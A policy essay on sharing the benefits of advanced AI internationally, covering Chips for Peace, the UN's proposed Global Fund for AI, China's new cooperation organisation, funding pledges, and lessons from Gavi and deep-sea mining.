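The idea of offering benefits in exchange for restraint comes from nuclear policy. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which would give countries help with nuclear energy and medicine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for such help. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar arrangement for AI called Chips for Peace. Member states would regulate their own advanced AI, keep dangerous models and chips away from outsiders, and share the benefits with one another.

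Dennis and colleagues count such grand bargains as successes in other fields. The nuclear bargain has mostly succeeded, since nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and very few have built nuclear weapons. But India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI would be harder to police than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a thief can carry a copy of a model on a small drive.

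Countries differ in what they could offer in a bargain over sharing AI. The Netherlands makes machines that chip factories can't do without, so its cooperation on export controls is worth a lot to the United States. India or the United Arab Emirates could agree not to build certain models. Malawi has no advanced AI programme and no chip industry, so a promise to follow safety rules would require little change from it and be worth little to anyone else. It has a vote at the UN, but so do more than 190 other countries. Strategic sharing would therefore tend to favour middle-income and rich countries over the people with the strongest moral claim.

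A country with something to give up would also have to believe the promise. Suppose its own AI programme is worth $2 billion a year, and the United States offers access to American AI worth $5 billion a year if it shuts the programme down. The offer is attractive if the country thinks the United States is more than 40% likely to keep its word. But after five years the country's engineers will have left and its laboratories will be out of date. The United States could then cut the benefit to $1 billion, and the country would have to accept because it would no longer have an alternative.

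The two sides could reduce this risk by moving in small steps, so that neither ever depends heavily on the other's next move. The supplier could also hand over something valuable in advance, such as shares in AI companies or money held by a third party. But these assets would be only as safe as the place where they are held. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. They had good reasons, but the freeze showed other governments that a foreign power can block access to assets they thought were theirs. And if AI made one country far stronger than all the others, there might be no penalty large enough to hold it to an agreement.

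Sharing could also start the competition it was meant to prevent. Suppose two countries want a prize worth 100, and the weaker one has a 10% chance of winning it. If competing costs 15, the weaker country should stay out, because its expected gain is only 10. If the leader shares technology that raises the weaker country's chance to 25%, competing becomes worthwhile. A promised share of the prize would have the opposite effect, because the weaker country would get something even if it lost. Dennis and colleagues draw a similar warning from formal models of AI races. This risk is a good reason to offer a serious rival money or medicines instead of technical knowledge.

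Bargains work best when both sides would suffer from the same accident. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other countries, including China, because debris from a collision could hit any country's satellites. Tools that defend computers against AI-assisted attacks might also be suitable for sharing. The United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). So some cooperation on safety is possible between rivals without a broad agreement on sharing benefits.

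### Proposed institutions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would bring advanced AI to people who would otherwise go without. It would either work with existing companies, much as the alliance Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries, or build its own models. Ho and colleagues cautioned that people may lack the electricity, internet access and skills to use the technology, and that spreading powerful AI may also spread its dangers.

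An international body could much more realistically work with AI companies than compete with them at the frontier. Competing would require far more money than governments have so far been willing to give, whereas a body that negotiated bulk prices for clinics and schools could start with a few million dollars.

Other proposals combine sharing with strict limits on who may build AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested in 2023 that an international consortium should be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium would share the benefits fairly among the countries that signed its treaty. An open letter from the same year called for a treaty that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The treaty would also give countries access to safe AI systems, so that they have less reason to race.

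Governments haven't taken up either plan. Under both, the United States and China would give up control of a technology that each considers vital, in return for safety and a share of the gains. Limiting the benefits to signatories would give governments a reason to join, but it would leave out people whose rulers refused to sign. By Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument, a child in North Korea has the same claim as any other child, so a treaty would need some way to send at least medicines and food to countries outside it.

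### The UN's Global Fund for AI

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways to pay for it. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, contains the most detailed public design for the fund.

The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers by their capacity for AI. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts, little usable data and usually no national plan for AI. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no plan. The proposed fund would help these countries reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, so that they could test AI in public services and take part in international talks. It would start with $1–3 billion and aim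 to move a group of countries up a tier in two to four years. Countries would receive some of the money only after meeting agreed targets.

The United Nations counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. An equal split of $1–3 billion would give each country $11–33 million. Advanced chips cost about $30,000 each, so $11 million would buy about 360 of them, with nothing left for electricity or engineers. A share of this size is enough for a country to begin adapting models to local needs if it can split costs with its neighbours, but it would do little to bring power or internet access to its villages.

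All contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would have to apply the higher rate to $6 trillion of transactions or the lower rate to $30 trillion. The United Nations cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But it took almost 20 years to raise that amount, which is less than the $3 billion Guterres wants for the AI fund, and the charge is compulsory for passengers in France, Unitaid's main supporter.

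The United Nations also suggested that lenders could forgive a poor country's debts if it spent the savings on AI. This would help a country that has been repaying on time. But a country that was never going to repay would save nothing and would still have to find money for AI. Even a country that did save money might have better uses for it, such as vaccines.

Progress since then has been mostly procedural. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks what governments agreed in 2024, lists one milestone for the financing plan, submitting the report, and marks it "Completed". Guterres announced his $3 billion target the following February, and in July 2026 he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Global Issues reported. By early December those recommendations did not seem to have appeared, and no government or company seemed to have publicly pledged money.

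They may still appear, but Guterres, the fund's main advocate, will soon step down after a decade in office, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. His successor could adopt the fund, shrink it or drop it.

### The capacity-building network and the Global Dialogue

The UN has made more progress with help that doesn't require new money. Guterres asked governments to form a network of centres that would train people and share expertise, and according to UN India, he said in February 2026 that they had agreed. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. A university in the network might run courses for officials from poorer countries or let them use its computers. This could be valuable, but a government spends almost nothing to nominate a centre, and the number of centres doesn't show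 how many people they have trained.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva for two days in July. Dennis and colleagues had suggested the year before that it could host negotiations on benefit sharing. The agenda included the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't, along with human oversight and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The co-chairs later published a non-binding summary of the discussion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that participants called for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and wanted developing countries to help shape AI as well as use it.

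Interest in AI at the UN has grown much faster than spending. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

### China's organisation and the American position

Ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called it China's answer to the demands of the Global South, and that its founding agreement states that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, so its praise for the organisation is weak evidence of what the organisation will do.

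The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as a way to shape technology governance outside the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. At the same conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get about eight a year. Eight well-trained officials could make a difference to a small ministry, but would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

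The American government objects to international control over AI. In September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

There are reasonable arguments for his position, since a global regulator might move slowly and authoritarian governments would have a say in it. But these objections apply to a body that makes rules, while the Global Fund for AI would give out grants. A country could contribute to it without letting anyone else regulate American companies. The stronger American objection to the fund is probably that Washington would rather choose its own recipients and promote American products.

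Under President Biden, the United States announced a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with a pledge of $100 million for training and access in developing countries. Trump administration officials have stressed the value of spreading American technology to counter rivals' influence.

Competition between the United States and China could benefit poor countries, because each has a reason to improve on the other's offer. Ethiopia can send officials to train in China and still buy American software. It would lose this advantage if either power required its partners to use only its technology, or if a quarrel led one of them to cut off a service that Ethiopian hospitals relied on.

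### Pledges, payments and statements

In the latest proposal, participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, called on governments, businesses and charities to work together to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The summit's closing document also urged them to invest more in AI skills and infrastructure in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Regional pools are a good way for small countries to avoid paying for idle chips, but no funding amount or donor appears in the published accounts of the call.

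Signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a statement linked to COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference in Turkey, agreed that all countries need finance, data and computing capacity to use AI for climate action. They also agreed that the pledge's aims "create no new obligations".

| Effort | What it amounts to so far | Size |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | A target and a design | $3 billion sought |
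| Africa AI fund, 2025 | An announcement | $60 billion |
| Gates Foundation's work on AI for health, schools and farming | A commitment | $1 billion |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | A pledge | $100 million |
| AI programme for Africa by Britain, Canada, the US and the Gates Foundation, 2023 | A pledge | £80 million |
| China's training places | A pledge | 5,000 places over five years |
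| US Export-Import Bank's financing for AI purchases, 2020–2023 | Approved financing | Nearly $8 million |
| UN capacity-building network | Centres nominated by more than 20 countries | No cash figure |
| Bridgetown Call and Antalya pledge | Statements | No money |

The largest figure in the table, $60 billion for a fund that African leaders and their partners resolved in early 2025 to create, is also among the least certain. The United Nations warned that several recent announcements about AI funding lacked an identified source of money. It also found that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from recent initiatives, even if this fund covered the whole continent.

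The smallest sum is the closest to being paid, because the bank had approved the financing. The Gates Foundation has committed a third of what Guterres is asking the world to provide. Its commitment is more credible than most of the others because one organisation controls the money and has a long record of spending what it promises.

None of these totals shows how much has reached clinics or farmers. Donors could fix this cheaply by publishing, for each programme, how much they promised, how much they have paid and how many people received something. The United Nations has proposed a platform for funders to coordinate their projects, and it could collect these figures even if the fund never opens.

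### What vaccines and the seabed suggest

Gavi, which governments, UN agencies and the Gates Foundation helped to found in 2000, is the most encouraging precedent for sharing a new technology. It combines the vaccine orders of dozens of poor countries, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys the doses. If a factory costs $100 million and each dose costs another 50 cents to make, a maker with orders for 20 million doses has to charge at least $5.50 a dose to cover its costs. With combined orders for 200 million, it can charge $1. The price of a vaccine against five childhood diseases fell from about $3.50 a dose in the early 2000s to below $1 by 2017.

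To make donors keep their promises, Gavi also had some governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank helped turn these pledges into bonds, so that investors supplied the money immediately and the governments repaid them later. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years of operation, according to the United Nations. Gavi has since helped vaccinate more than a billion children.

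Gavi's record was much worse when supplies ran short. In 2021 it and its partners aimed to deliver two billion doses of Covid vaccine through COVAX. They delivered fewer than half by the end of the year, partly because rich countries had bought most of the early supply and India had stopped exports to protect its own people. Pooled buying, which works when a manufacturer can easily make more, does little good when the most powerful buyers want the entire supply.

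Deep-sea mining is a precedent that stalled. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. A new International Seabed Authority would license mining companies and share the proceeds fairly, with special attention to developing countries. A company that wanted to mine would have to identify two sites of equal value, leave one for the Authority or poorer countries, and be willing to sell them its technology.

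The United States refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and other industrial countries objected too. In 1994 governments dropped the requirement to transfer technology to win them over, but the US Senate still hasn't approved the treaty. By 2025 members of the International Seabed Authority had not agreed on rules for commercial mining, so they had no royalties to share. That April President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, outside the Authority.

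Bostrom and O'Keefe both hope that companies will promise to share while the profits are still hypothetical. Seabed mining shows that hypothetical profits can be hard to share too, since rich countries fought over the terms decades before anyone could mine. But mining at a depth of four kilometres is also expensive and may do serious environmental damage, so there might have been little to share under any treaty, whereas AI companies already have large revenues.

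Language tools and medical AI are more like childhood vaccines than seabed minerals, because suppliers can serve more people cheaply and no powerful country loses by it. A group of health ministries could jointly negotiate a price for a diagnostic model, and donors could sign binding pledges to pay for it. Advanced chips are closer to Covid vaccines in 2021. If the largest companies want every chip factories can make, a Caribbean purchasing pool will have to outbid them or wait.

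Unlike Gavi, the Global Fund for AI also lacks a result that donors can count. Gavi can report how many children it has vaccinated, but it is harder to say when a country has reached the UN's minimum level of AI capacity. A country could also meet the targets by writing a strategy and installing a few hundred chips without making anyone healthier or better paid.
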